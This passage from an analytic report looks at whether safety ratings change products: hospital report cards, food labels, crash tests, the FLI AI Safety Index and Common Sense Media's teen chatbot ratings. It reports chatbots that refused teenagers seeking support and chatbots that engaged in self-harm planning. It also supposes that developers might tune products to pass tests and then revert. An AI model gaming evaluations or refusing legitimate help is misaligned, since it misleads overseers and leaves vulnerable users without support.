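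The sicker patients did worse as a result. Their rate of readmission for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points from a base of 9.4%, and their rate of second heart attacks rose by about half a point from 5.5%. Their death rate rose by 0.8 points if New York's report cards are assumed to have taken effect in 1993, but showed no clear change if the date is assumed to be 1991. Healthier patients had slightly fewer readmissions for heart failure. Yet the published measure improved, as deaths within a year among patients who'd had a bypass fell by about one percentage point.

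The one clear benefit of the report cards was that severely ill patients increasingly went to teaching hospitals, which may have been better equipped to treat them. The study covers at most the first four years, and Dranove and colleagues caution that ratings could bring large benefits later, once weak hospitals have had time to improve or close.

An AI developer could select its cases too. It might program a chatbot to end any conversation that mentions suicide, which would leave testers with few dangerous answers to record. A teenager in crisis might then turn to a worse chatbot or to nobody. A rater would have to count the people a product turns away, as well as those it answers, to notice this.

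Dranove and colleagues report that many private insurers and groups of large employers used published death rates when choosing which hospitals and doctors to include in their networks. They also cite research by Mukamel and Mushlin, who found that highly rated hospitals and physicians in New York gained market share. That gain could have come from insurers' contracts, patients' choices or cardiologists' referrals. To isolate the insurers' effect, a researcher would have to compare the contracts of surgeons who had different scores but similar prices, locations and experience. It is similarly hard to tell whether safety ratings influence a company that says it checks them before buying AI, because it may choose the supplier it would have chosen anyway.

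### Packaged food

Chile introduced the first compulsory nationwide warning labels for packaged food in June 2016. A product with more than 350 calories or 22.5 grams of sugar per 100 grams had to carry a warning on the front, with similar rules for salt and saturated fat. *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies* (Barahona, Otero and Otero, 2023) studied the labels' effect on breakfast cereal using the purchases of 524,000 regular Walmart customers between May 2015 and March 2018. The data made it possible to separate the effect of shoppers switching cereals from the effect of producers changing their recipes.

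After allowing for prices, sales of labeled cereals fell by 26.4% relative to unlabeled ones and did not recover during the study. Labeled cereals' own sales may have fallen by less, because a shopper who switches to an unlabeled cereal both lowers labeled sales and raises unlabeled ones.

The labels affected sales most when they surprised people. Barahona and colleagues asked 1,500 people in Argentina to estimate the sugar and calories in each cereal, to learn what shoppers believed without labels. The estimates tracked the true content fairly well for sugar (a correlation of 0.76) but poorly for calories (0.26). Labeled cereals that people had thought were low in calories lost about 40% of their sales relative to unlabeled ones, and the loss lasted. Cereals that people already knew were high in calories had a smaller drop, which faded after six months.

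Producers also changed their recipes. Of the 55 cereals above the calorie limit in 2016, 13 no longer exceeded it by 2018, and eight of those were right at the limit. Nine of the 27 cereals above the sugar limit of 22.5 grams also came down, six of them to between 20 and 22.5 grams. Across all cereals, weighted by their sales before the law, sugar content fell by 11.5% and calories by 2.8%. The clustering at the limits is strong evidence that the labels caused these changes, because a general shift in taste toward healthier food would not have produced it.

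Barahona and colleagues used an economic model to estimate the value of each response. If producers had changed nothing, better choices by shoppers would have been worth 1.1% of what they spent on cereal. The benefit was 70% larger when producers could also change their prices and recipes, but unlabeled cereals became 5.5% more expensive relative to labeled ones. The estimate assumes that the new recipes tasted the same, and is too high if they tasted worse.

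The law that required the labels also banned schools from selling labeled products and banned advertising them to children under 14. These rules gave producers more reasons to avoid a label, although Barahona and colleagues report that allowing for the effects of advertising did not change their main results. *Single-Threshold Food Labeling Policies* (Barahona, Otero and colleagues, 2024) looked beyond cereal and estimated that Chilean consumers cut their sugar intake by 9% and their calories by 6%. Shoppers mostly chose healthier products of the same kind, and producers changed their recipes much more for some kinds of food than for others.

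In the cereal study's model, a stricter sugar limit did better than the one that told shoppers most about the differences between products, because producers also respond to labels. The stricter limit reduced sugar intake by a further 38% and raised the benefit to consumers by 20%. An AI rater that wants developers to improve might similarly set a standard that most current products fail, provided that developers could meet it at a reasonable cost.

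### Cars

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US nonprofit funded by car insurers, publishes crash-test ratings of Good, Acceptable, Marginal or Poor. In 2012 it introduced the small-overlap test, in which only a quarter of the car's width, on the driver's side, hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour. The test imitates hitting a tree or pole with the front corner, where the impact misses most of the structure that protects people in other frontal crashes. Most models did badly at first. By mid-2016, 13 manufacturers had altered the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of these then earned a Good rating.

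To find out whether the improvements also protected the front passenger, IIHS engineers took seven small SUVs with Good ratings and crashed them on the passenger's side. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that only the Hyundai Tucson performed well enough for a Good rating. Three others would have been rated Acceptable, two Marginal and one, the Toyota RAV4, Poor. The barrier pushed up to 13 inches further into the RAV4 on the passenger's side than on the driver's side, and the door opened. Toyota and Nissan had visibly built the two sides differently. The Subaru Forester and Mazda CX-5 looked the same on both sides but also gave the passenger less protection, probably because their makers had used stronger or thicker material only where the barrier would hit in the test.

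This is unusually good evidence that a rating changed a product. The two sides of a car share a manufacturer, a model year and a market, so a new law or a general concern for safety should have improved both. In several models, only the side that affected the rating improved as much as it needed to. The comparison is imperfect because the mountings for the steering wheel and pedals can strengthen the driver's side regardless of the rating.

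IIHS had itself encouraged manufacturers to fix the driver's side first if that let them improve more models quickly, since every car has a driver and many trips have no passenger. Drivers gained real protection, but the gap between the two sides might have lasted if IIHS had not looked for it. The two SUVs that IIHS checked showed no such gap in an older test, in which the barrier covers 40% of the car's width. Countries that drive on the left run that older test on the opposite side, so manufacturers who sell around the world need both sides to pass, whereas only IIHS ran the small-overlap test.

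IIHS said in 2016 that it might start rating the passenger's side, and did so in 2017. It also required an Acceptable or Good result for its top award for 2018. IIHS's *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings* (2017) reports that none of the cars in the first official group had the serious structural weakness of the RAV4. These were midsize cars rather than small SUVs, so comparing the two groups does not reliably show improvement. But many of the midsize cars had new passenger airbags that seemed designed for the IIHS test and for a similar one that the government was considering. Not every manufacturer fixed the problem quickly, as the Forester kept its Marginal rating through the 2018 model year. Most vehicles now earn a Good rating on both sides, according to IIHS's *About our tests*.

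The same thing happened with the back seat. While IIHS's 40% test had a dummy only in the driver's seat, protection improved faster in the front than in the rear. IIHS added a dummy behind the driver in 2022. Tests also stop distinguishing between cars once nearly all of them do well. When IIHS began testing side crashes in 2003, about one vehicle in five earned a Good rating, and almost all now do. IIHS's *Small SUVs struggle in new, tougher side test* describes 20 models that all rated Good on the old test but whose results varied widely on a new one, which hits the car with 82% more energy. AI raters will have to replace their tests much more often, since many AI benchmarks go from hard to nearly solved within a year or two.

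IIHS can check its ratings against real deaths. Drivers of cars rated Good in the original side test were 70% less likely to die in a left-side crash than drivers of cars rated Poor. In the driver-side small-overlap test, drivers of cars rated Good were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash of any kind than drivers of cars rated Poor. These are the institute's own figures, and cautious drivers may be more likely to buy highly rated cars. Still, no AI rater yet has even this much evidence that people who use highly rated products come to less harm.

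### What carries over to AI

The crash tests suggest that, when there are few companies to compare, a researcher could measure a rating's effect by comparing the tested and untested parts of a single product. Suppose a benchmark covers dangerous medical advice in English but not in Polish. If a developer's chatbot improves in English after a bad score and stays the same in Polish, the benchmark probably caused the improvement, and the developer has protected only some of its users. If both languages improve equally, the rating may have prompted a broader repair, or the developer may have planned the change already. Keeping the prompts secret, as MLCommons does, would not reveal a gap between the tested and untested parts.

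Buyers can also do less with ratings when few developers compete. A Chilean shopper who rejects one cereal can pick another from the same shelf, but a company that needs the most capable AI model may have only two or three to choose from. A low rating will not change its choice if the alternatives have similar ratings or cannot do the job. Governments also required hygiene grades in restaurant windows and food labels on the front of packets, so customers saw them when choosing. Most AI ratings are on the rater's website, so buyers have to look for them.

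Cars change less often than AI products, so their ratings can stay accurate for longer. IIHS buys most of its test cars from dealers, as an ordinary customer would, and a result can apply for several years until the manufacturer redesigns the model. An AI developer can replace a chatbot's underlying model, loosen a filter or rewrite its instructions at any time without changing the product's name, so a rating may describe safeguards that no longer exist or a fault that the developer has already fixed. The developer can also respond to a rating far faster than a car maker, which may have to wait for the next redesign to strengthen a frame, but it can easily undo the improvement after the test.

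AI raters also lack an agreed test. The US government and IIHS crash cars in different ways too, but both measure physical damage and can compare their results with records of real crashes. Nobody keeps comparable records of the injuries and deaths linked to each chatbot, or of how many hours people spend using it. When two raters disagree about which developer is safer, there is therefore no count of harm to show which ranking better predicts danger.

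The crash-test comparison is weakest for harm to people who never chose the product. Car buyers use frontal crash ratings to protect their own families, and diners avoid restaurants with a C grade to protect their own health. IIHS does test whether automatic braking avoids pedestrians, but the same systems also help the driver avoid a collision. The studies of restaurants, surgery and cereal all measured how people responded to risks to themselves or their patients, so they give little reason to expect customers to punish a developer for endangering strangers.

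## How AI companies' safety practices moved across repeated gradings

FLI has graded AI developers four times in its AI Safety Index, the longest record of what companies did after outsiders began scoring their safety practices. The average score of the six companies graded in every edition rose from 1.25 (a D) in December 2024 to 1.57 in July 2025 and 1.74 in December 2025, then fell to 1.63 (a D+) in July 2026.

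### The grades

The first column below comes from the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) and the others from the three later editions. Z.ai appeared as Zhipu AI in the first two editions.

| | Dec 2024 | Jul 2025 | Dec 2025 | Jul 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
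| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F (0.65) | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | D (1.11) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D- (0.75) | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | – | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F (0.33) |
| *Indicators* | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| *Reviewers* | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
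| *Companies answering the survey* | 2 of 6 | 3 of 7 | 5 of 8 | 5 of 9 |

The biggest gains came between the first two editions, when FLI also made its biggest changes to the test. In 2024 the transparency domain had five indicators: lobbying, testimony to policymakers, leaders' statements about catastrophic risk, openness about safety evaluations, and a transparency score from Stanford. By the July 2025 edition, only the indicator on leaders' statements clearly remained. The new indicators included whether a company publishes its system prompts, the standing instructions it gives its chatbot. Anthropic's grade in this domain rose from D+ to A-, OpenAI's from D- to B, and Google DeepMind's from D to B. Because each domain makes up a sixth of the total, the higher grade added at least 0.28 points to Google DeepMind's overall score. That score rose by only 0.21, so the company's average across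 the other five domains fell.

DeepSeek's score nearly tripled in December 2025 and then lost most of the gain. FLI had earlier warned that its method was Western-centric and might mark Chinese companies down. For the December 2025 edition, it gave reviewers a guide to Chinese regulation and added Yi Zeng, a professor in Beijing, to the panel. FLI also credited DeepSeek's employees with speaking out more about the risks of advanced AI, but the company still had not published a safety framework. The guide cannot fully explain the rise, because reviewers had it again in July 2026, when the score dropped.

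A one-step change in a grade is weak evidence that a company did anything differently. Only four reviewers have served on all four panels, and grades can change even when a company's framework has not. xAI last updated its safety framework in August 2025, but its grade for safety frameworks fell from a D+ that December to a D the following July. OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025, but its grade in the same domain rose from a C in July 2025 to a C+ in both later editions.

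The dates of a company's actions are more informative than its grades, because FLI's request cannot have caused an action that came before it. When a company acted after the request, the timing alone is not enough to establish whether the request or something else was the cause.

### Answering the survey

The first survey by the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had 85 questions. xAI and Zhipu AI answered it, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta only pointed to material they had already published, and OpenAI declined to support the project. FLI lowered the transparency grade by one step for companies that did not engage. It then cut the survey to 34 questions. OpenAI first answered in July 2025, when FLI recorded no response from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or DeepSeek (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Anthropic and Google DeepMind first answered that December. FLI's press release, *AI Company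 Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), could be read as saying that all five respondents were new, but only those two were. Meta first answered in 2026.

Four large developers that gave no substantive answers to FLI's survey in 2024 now give them. This is the most direct response to the Index on record, because no law requires anyone to fill in the survey. Taking part also requires little effort, especially now that the survey is shorter, and it has counted as an indicator since July 2025. If reviewers weigh the ten information-sharing indicators equally, raising that one from the lowest mark to the highest would add about 0.07 points to a company's overall score.

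Answering the Future of Life Institute's survey may help a company by giving reviewers evidence they would otherwise lack. Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy, but Google described its rules in the survey. Because of that, the institute rated the quality of Google's policy at 5.6 out of 10 in July 2026, slightly above the 5.4 it gave OpenAI's published policy.

Max Tegmark, FLI's chair, said in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" and that the higher participation showed the companies cared. This would be valuable evidence if it came from the companies, but Tegmark leads the organization that publishes the Index, and the article quotes no one at a developer who confirms his account.

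xAI answered the first three surveys but not the fourth. Its score fell by 0.52 points in that edition, far more than the loss of one indicator could explain. The reviewers had other complaints, including gaps in xAI's tests for dangerous capabilities and no sign of a meaningful safety team. But its silence also left them with less to go on. To judge its whistleblowing rules, for instance, FLI had to reuse the answers xAI gave for the December 2025 edition. Part of xAI's fall may therefore reflect missing information rather than worse practice.

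The four companies that did not answer the survey in 2026 ranked in the bottom four. Weak companies may see little point in answering, but not answering may also make a company look weaker than it is. Because the survey is voluntary, a company with bad grades can also easily show its displeasure by not answering, which leaves outsiders with the least information about the developers that worry them most.

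### Publishing whistleblowing policies

Employees are often the first to learn that a developer has skipped a test or misled a regulator. A public whistleblowing policy lets outsiders check what protection those employees have if they report it. OpenAI published its policy in October 2024, after press reports about its severe non-disparagement terms, which barred people from criticizing the company. The first Index came out two months later, so it did not influence that decision.

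In July 2025, FLI advised Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to publish full policies, as OpenAI had, and described its suggestions as ways to raise a score with relatively modest effort. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist on the first panel, had told Time that such indexes could highlight good practices and encourage competitors to adopt them. In its dealings with FLI for the next edition, Anthropic promised a public version, which it released in December 2025. The other three companies had not released theirs by June 2026.

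One company in four, Anthropic, followed the advice to publish its whistleblowing policy, and it had other reasons to do so. California's SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed in September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026, protects employees who report catastrophic risks and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel. SB 53's rules on internal reporting do not explain why Anthropic would publish its policy, but the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI might, since it lists posting the policy on a company's website as an example of a healthy risk culture. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, was also publicly campaigning for companies to publish their policies. It helped FLI research its whistleblowing indicators, so the campaign and the grade were hardly separate sources of pressure.

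The law's influence is easier to see at Meta. Meta told FLI in 2026 that it was developing a way for staff to report any "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from catastrophic risk, which closely follows the wording of SB 53. FLI had advised Meta in July 2025 to publish a policy, which Meta still has not done in full.

A published policy can also have large gaps. FLI's July 2026 comparison scored each company on 29 features drawn mostly from international standards. Anthropic had the highest average, 5.7 out of 10. It earned full marks for specifically protecting reports about AI safety, such as reports that it breached its own safety framework, but zero for confirming receipt within seven days, reporting back within three months and allowing appeals. No company scored above zero for measuring whether its reporting system works.

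The reviewers also found that several companies did not follow their own written rules. They marked Meta down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, although its policy had scored a respectable 4.7. If FLI rewarded only publishing a policy, a company could earn credit without making it any safer for employees to speak out.

### Promises to pause

All six companies in the first Index had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They pledged to write safety frameworks with conditions for pausing development if they could not manage the risks. The promise to pause is the hardest one in such a framework to keep, because a company that pauses may fall behind its rivals.

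According to the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided their safety pledges by July 2026. Anthropic had committed to pausing on its own, but under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy it will only consider a pause, depending on what competitors do. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor behaves differently. The reviewers judged that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had also backslid.

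These companies' grades for safety frameworks nevertheless went up:

| Safety frameworks grade | Dec 2024 | Jul 2025 | Dec 2025 | Jul 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | D+ | C | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | D- | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D- | D+ | C+ | C |
| Meta | F | D+ | D+ | C- |

Anthropic received its best grade in this domain in the same edition in which a reviewer wrote that its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The most likely explanation is that its framework had become more detailed in other respects, with clearer risk tiers and a commitment to outside reviews, and that the panel gave these changes more weight than the retreat. FLI's choice of indicators may have contributed. In 2024, "conditional pauses" was one of eight indicators in the domain. Since July 2025 the domain has had four broader indicators, none of them specifically about pausing.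 A developer could therefore improve its grade by writing a more detailed framework while withdrawing the promise that would constrain it most.

In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed having the option to slow or pause, provided that other well-resourced companies in several countries also stopped, on terms everyone could verify. There is a serious argument for that condition, because if one careful developer stops and the others continue, the dangerous model arrives anyway and the careful developer has less say over how. The reviewers object that if each company's restraint depends on its competitors', the least careful company sets the standard for all. FLI adds that the companies' proposals do not define what would trigger a pause or who would judge. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has served on every panel, said in FLI's summary of the edition that companies now plan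 to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so."

Nothing suggests that grading caused the retreat, and competition explains it much better. The companies might have retreated sooner or further without the Index. But none of the four kept its original promise, despite the prospect of public criticism from FLI.

FLI had no more success with another demanding request. In July 2025 it asked every company to publish a first concrete plan, however imperfect, for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The best grade for existential safety, the domain that covers such plans, was D+ in both December 2024 and July 2026. Tegmark told Fortune (2025) that reviewers found it "kind of jarring" that companies trying to build superintelligence had no plan for managing it safely.

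### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

An older series, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, gives better evidence that asking can work, at least for disclosure. The index is led by researchers at Stanford and grades developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products run on. FLI used it as the Stanford score in its first edition. In October 2023, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues used public information to score ten developers on 100 indicators, such as whether a company says where its training data came from, how much computing power it used and how many people use the model. The average score was 37 out of 100.

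For the second edition, in May 2024, the researchers kept the same 100 indicators but asked developers to submit reports on themselves. Fourteen did, and the average score rose to 58. Each developer released previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators. The researchers could trace these disclosures to their own request rather than infer an effect from the change in the average score. The result still overstates how open the whole industry had become, because developers that agree to report on themselves are probably more open than those that refuse. Most of the 14 also continued to withhold information on the same subjects as before, including the copyright status of their training data and the workers who label it.

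After this gain, the average score fell to 40 in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. That edition added indicators on how companies acquire data and monitor use, and included Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, so part of the fall reflects changes in the test and in the companies graded. xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for the lowest score, 14, while IBM scored 95. Disclosure also lasts less well than a strengthened car frame, because describing the training data for one model does not cover the next, and the Index does not oblige a developer to disclose again.

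The 2025 edition suggests that the best-known developers score in the middle because a very low score would embarrass them, but they gain little from being the most transparent. FLI's grades are consistent with this. Anthropic has led all four of FLI's editions, and its score has stayed between 2.64 and 2.67 since July 2025. OpenAI is about a third of a point behind, so Anthropic can keep first place without improving.

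### Laws, campaigns and the companies' replies

While FLI was grading companies, new laws addressed many of the same practices as the Index. SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 contain similar provisions, and the EU Code asks its signatories for measurable thresholds. In December 2025, FLI made signing the EU Code an indicator in the Index. A company that signs to make compliance easier now also earns credit in the Index, so readers can't tell from its higher grade whether it cared about compliance or the Index.

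The wording of Anthropic's two published frameworks suggests that SB 53 shaped the newer one. The Frontier Compliance Framework, from March 2026, defines the harms it covers as including more than 50 deaths in one incident or $1 billion in damage, which are the law's figures. Anthropic says its older, voluntary policy uses "catastrophic risk" in a different sense, for more extreme outcomes. The weakened pause pledge is in that older policy, which the law did not prompt.

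Differences between countries also suggest that grading alone does not explain which companies published safety frameworks. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks when the first Index appeared. Meta and xAI followed in 2025, and all five are American companies or belong to one. Z.ai, a Chinese company, has been in every edition. In July 2025 FLI specifically advised it to publish the framework it had promised in Seoul, but a year later it still had not. Repeated grading was evidently not enough for Z.ai, though one company is limited evidence, and Chinese developers answer to regulators who expect other kinds of documents. US law does not explain everything either, because Meta and xAI published their first frameworks before California passed SB 53, when the promise they had made in Seoul was coming due.

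The companies' public replies give little evidence of whether the grades changed their practices. None of the six companies graded in December 2024 commented to Time. When Reuters asked about the December 2025 edition, xAI replied "Legacy media lies", apparently an automatic response to reporters. Google DeepMind told Reuters that it would keep improving safety and governance as its models advanced, but did not name any change it had made because of a grade.

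Mistral, which came last in 2026, disputed the standard. It told Axios that the Index penalizes companies that release their models for anyone to download and modify. It argued that its customers can build the safety controls they need, and that letting a few companies make such decisions behind closed doors is also a risk. This objection is partly valid, because someone who adapts a downloaded model may make it safer than the version FLI tests. But another user can strip the safeguards out, and Mistral could publish a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy without closing its models. Axios also pointed out that several of the reviewers are prominent critics of the race to build advanced AI. A developer that sees the panel as opponents has less reason to seek a better grade, unless its customers, staff or regulators take the grade seriously.

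## How chatbots changed after ratings for children and teenagers

Most of the large chatbot makers that Common Sense Media rated badly from April 2025 onward changed their products for young users. But the changes often came before the rating, or within weeks of a lawsuit or press investigation, and the companies rarely mentioned the ratings when they explained the changes.

A dash in the table means that Common Sense Media and the press coverage discussed below report nothing.

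| Product and rating | Change for young users | Company's stated reason | Other pressure at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI: Unacceptable, Apr 30, 2025 | Before: some guardrails for teens. After: no open-ended chat for minors from Nov 2025 | News reports, and feedback from regulators, safety experts and parents | Families' lawsuits from 2024; questions from two senators, Apr 2025 |
| Meta AI: Unacceptable, Aug 28, 2025 | Before: limits on sexual role-play with minors, Apr 2025. After: retraining on self-harm, suicide, disordered eating and romance, announced Aug 29 | To give priority to teen safety | Press investigations, Apr and Aug 2025; a senator's letter, Sep 2025 |
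| Gemini Under 13 and Gemini for teens: High, Sep 5, 2025 | After: more safeguards | Some answers had not worked as intended | State and federal scrutiny of chatbots |
| ChatGPT: High, Oct 23, 2025 | Before: parental controls, Sep 2025 | – | Raine family's lawsuit, Aug 2025; Senate hearing, Sep 2025 |
| Sora, OpenAI's video app: Unacceptable, Oct 23, 2025 | Before: a few parental settings | – | – |
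| Grok: Unacceptable, Jan 27, 2026 | Before: an image feature moved behind a paywall | – | Investigations into explicit images of women and children |
| Mental health apps, May 18, 2026. Wysa: Unacceptable. Alongside and Sonar: judged safer. Earkick and Youper: unrated | Earkick and Youper vanished from app stores during testing | – | – |
| ChatGPT for Teens: Unacceptable, Oct 2026 | Before: new teen mode, Aug 2026. During the rater's review: a corrected help page | To help teenagers learn to use AI in a healthy way | California's Adam's Law, signed Sep 2026 |

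In response to the ratings, Meta fixed specific answers, Google and OpenAI split their products by age, and Character.AI withdrew a feature. OpenAI later disputed the test.

### Repairing specific answers

Common Sense Media (2025) assessed Meta AI, which is open to users as young as 13, and reported that it had joined in planning suicide and drug use and had kept returning to extreme weight-loss goals. A day later, Meta promised to train its chatbots not to engage with teenagers on self-harm, suicide, disordered eating or potentially inappropriate romance. Three of those four topics were among Common Sense Media's main complaints, and Meta could have seen the findings before publication.

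Press coverage, rather than the rating, may explain the change. Zeff (2025), in *Meta updates chatbot rules to avoid inappropriate topics with teen users*, wrote that the change followed an investigative report on Meta's lack of safeguards for minors. Meta had also restricted its chatbots after earlier press coverage, four months before the rating. In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's chatbots would engage in sexual role-play with minors, and Meta called the findings "manufactured" but restricted such conversations.

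Common Sense Media had also complained that teenagers who sought healthy support from Meta AI often got the reply "Sorry, I can't help". Training the chatbot to avoid the subject of self-harm may make that reply more common, unless Meta also trains it to point teenagers toward help.

In November 2025 Common Sense Media (2025) found that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI had all become better at handling explicit talk of suicide and self-harm, but still failed to recognize many other mental health conditions. This suggests that the companies had fixed the answers most likely to appear in a lawsuit or a newspaper. The shared improvement is also evidence against the ratings as the main cause. Common Sense Media had rated Claude "minimal risk" in August 2024, according to Axios' *Chatbots pose unique risks to teens*, yet Claude improved on the same subject as Meta AI, which had the worst possible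 rating. The four companies' ratings had little in common, but all four had seen families sue them or their competitors over teenagers' deaths.

### How a company splits a chatbot by age

To split a chatbot by age, a company has to work out which accounts belong to minors and make the chatbot behave differently for them. OpenAI's teen mode is the best documented example. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes it as a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features that ChatGPT turns on for accounts that belong, or seem to belong, to people aged 13 to 17.

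Users give their age when they open a ChatGPT account, but Common Sense Media's testers never had to prove theirs. Because users can give a false age, OpenAI said in January 2026 that it would also predict age with a machine-learning model. The prediction is based on how old the account is, when and how the person uses it, what they talk about and what age they gave. An adult wrongly classified as a teenager can leave teen mode by proving their age to an outside verification company.

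OpenAI's age prediction failed in Common Sense Media's tests. Testers registered accounts as 19-year-olds and used them over many days. None switched to the teen mode, even after testers said they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. OpenAI may have set the model to be cautious about classifying users as teenagers because misclassified adults might leave. Character.AI, which had relied on the age users declared, built its own tool to estimate age from their chats and linked accounts.

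ChatGPT applies separate defaults once it has identified a user as a teenager. It turns on a setting called "Reduce sensitive content", which the teenager cannot turn off. Other defaults are weaker. Parents can schedule Study Hours, during which new chats start in a tutoring mode, but the schedule works by adding "@study" to the start of each message. A teenager who deletes that prefix gets the ordinary chatbot, which completed every assignment in the tests.

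To use parental controls, a parent must open an account and link it to the teenager's, with the teenager's agreement. The parent can then set hours of use and receive an alert when OpenAI's systems flag a conversation about suicide, self-harm, violence or disordered eating. Teenagers without a linked parent account still get the teen mode, but nobody receives an alert about them.

Separating users by age can therefore fail to protect teenagers who lied about their age, whose parents never linked an account, or who got around a default setting. Grok had more basic failures, since its "Kids Mode" produced harmful material even when it was on, and Common Sense Media (2026) found that the app did not effectively identify teenagers. Before that rating, xAI had responded to sexual images of children made with Grok by putting the image feature behind a paywall, which does not check users' ages.

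### Gemini and the charge of an adult product with filters

Google has one version of Gemini for children under 13 and another for teenagers. Common Sense Media rated both "High Risk" in *Google's Gemini Platforms for Kids and Teens Pose Risks Despite Added Filters* (2025). The testers concluded that each appeared to be the adult product with some extra safety features. The filters still let through material about sex and drugs, as well as unsafe mental health advice, and the chatbot treated children of very different ages alike. Google told TechCrunch that some of Gemini's answers had not worked as intended and that it had added safeguards.

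In its reply, Google came closer than any other company to admitting that a rating led to a fix. The reply addresses the complaint about particular answers but not the one about design, since added safeguards are more filters on the same adult model. Torney said that a platform for children must meet them "where they are". A 7-year-old and a 12-year-old may need different explanations of the same subject, which a filter can't provide because it only removes content.

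Google's approach has some advantages. A company can apply filters automatically to every account it identifies as a minor's and update them along with the adult product. Teenagers can ignore a separate children's app, as many do with products they consider babyish. Common Sense Media's staff do not oppose all such modes. Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, noted that OpenAI's teen mode was not a separate app like YouTube Kids, but still called distinct experiences for minors the right direction. A year earlier, the advocacy group Fairplay (2025) criticized OpenAI's plans more harshly, arguing that a "teen version" label does not make a product safe and that OpenAI should not aim ChatGPT at minors until it has proved it safe for them.

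In August 2024, Common Sense Media rated the teen version of Gemini "low risk" and credited it with stricter content policies than standard Gemini. A year later, it criticized much the same design and rated it high risk. Its 2024 chatbot reviews focused on bias, misinformation and transparency, while the 2025 assessment gave more attention to mental health. The change in rating is therefore probably due more to a tougher test than to a worse product.

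Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026) tested five apps in more than 3,100 exchanges. When testers simulated a crisis on Alongside and Sonar, which schools provide, a trained person phoned the test account's guardian within 15 minutes. Wysa had no human oversight and missed signs of psychiatric emergencies. Schools can pay for staff, but a free app with a billion users may not be able to pay for the same level of staffing, so a bad rating alone is unlikely to bring ChatGPT or Gemini up to the level of human oversight in Alongside and Sonar.

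### ChatGPT before and after its ratings

In early August 2025, Common Sense Media still rated ChatGPT a "moderate risk" for teenagers, according to a story carried by radio station KPUG. Later that month, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. On September 16, OpenAI announced an under-18 experience and new parental controls. The same day, Torney (2025) testified to a Senate committee that chatbots posed unacceptable risks to children and that federal agencies and state attorneys general were already acting against the industry.

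OpenAI introduced the controls that month, before Common Sense Media (2025) published its "High Risk" rating on October 23, so the rating cannot have caused them. Common Sense Media credited OpenAI with "meaningful progress", even though it raised ChatGPT's risk level from Moderate to High. The lawsuit and the Senate hearing are much more likely causes. OpenAI may have expected a new rating, but there is no sign that this influenced when it introduced the controls.

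One later improvement matches a specific complaint. In October 2025 testers found that alerts about suicide and self-harm often reached parents more than 24 hours late. In August and September 2026 they received two alerts from the new teen mode, both within an hour. OpenAI may have sped up its alerts in response, but two alerts are weak evidence, and two others that summer, just before the teen mode launched, took three hours and three days.

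Common Sense Media was able to measure how ChatGPT changed with the launch of ChatGPT for Teens on August 18, 2026, because it had already run a full set of prompts on teen accounts in July and early August. It ran the same prompts again from August 25. Three child psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource. Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* reports that, on those 201 prompts, ChatGPT supplied a hotline in 33% of cases before the launch and 23% after it. Referrals to a specific professional fell from 68% to 58%, while encouragement to tell a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%.

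ChatGPT's handling of homework also got worse after the launch. With the tutoring mode off, it completed the assignment in all 80 runs, up from about 80% before, even though a new reminder offered the mode in 91% of those runs.

These comparisons are better than most evidence about ratings because the prompts stayed the same. But they cannot isolate the effect of the teen mode, so they don't establish whether the new safeguards backfired. Common Sense Media acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and September. The accounts tested before the launch were all paid, while those tested afterward included free ones. Replies also became about half as long, which may have left less room for a hotline number.

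In 2025 Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT High for general use and Unacceptable for mental health support. The 2026 assessment merged the two and rated the chatbot Unacceptable, so the change from High does not prove that ChatGPT became more dangerous. The harsher rating is some evidence that the OpenAI Foundation's funding has not made Common Sense Media more lenient.

### OpenAI's objection to the test

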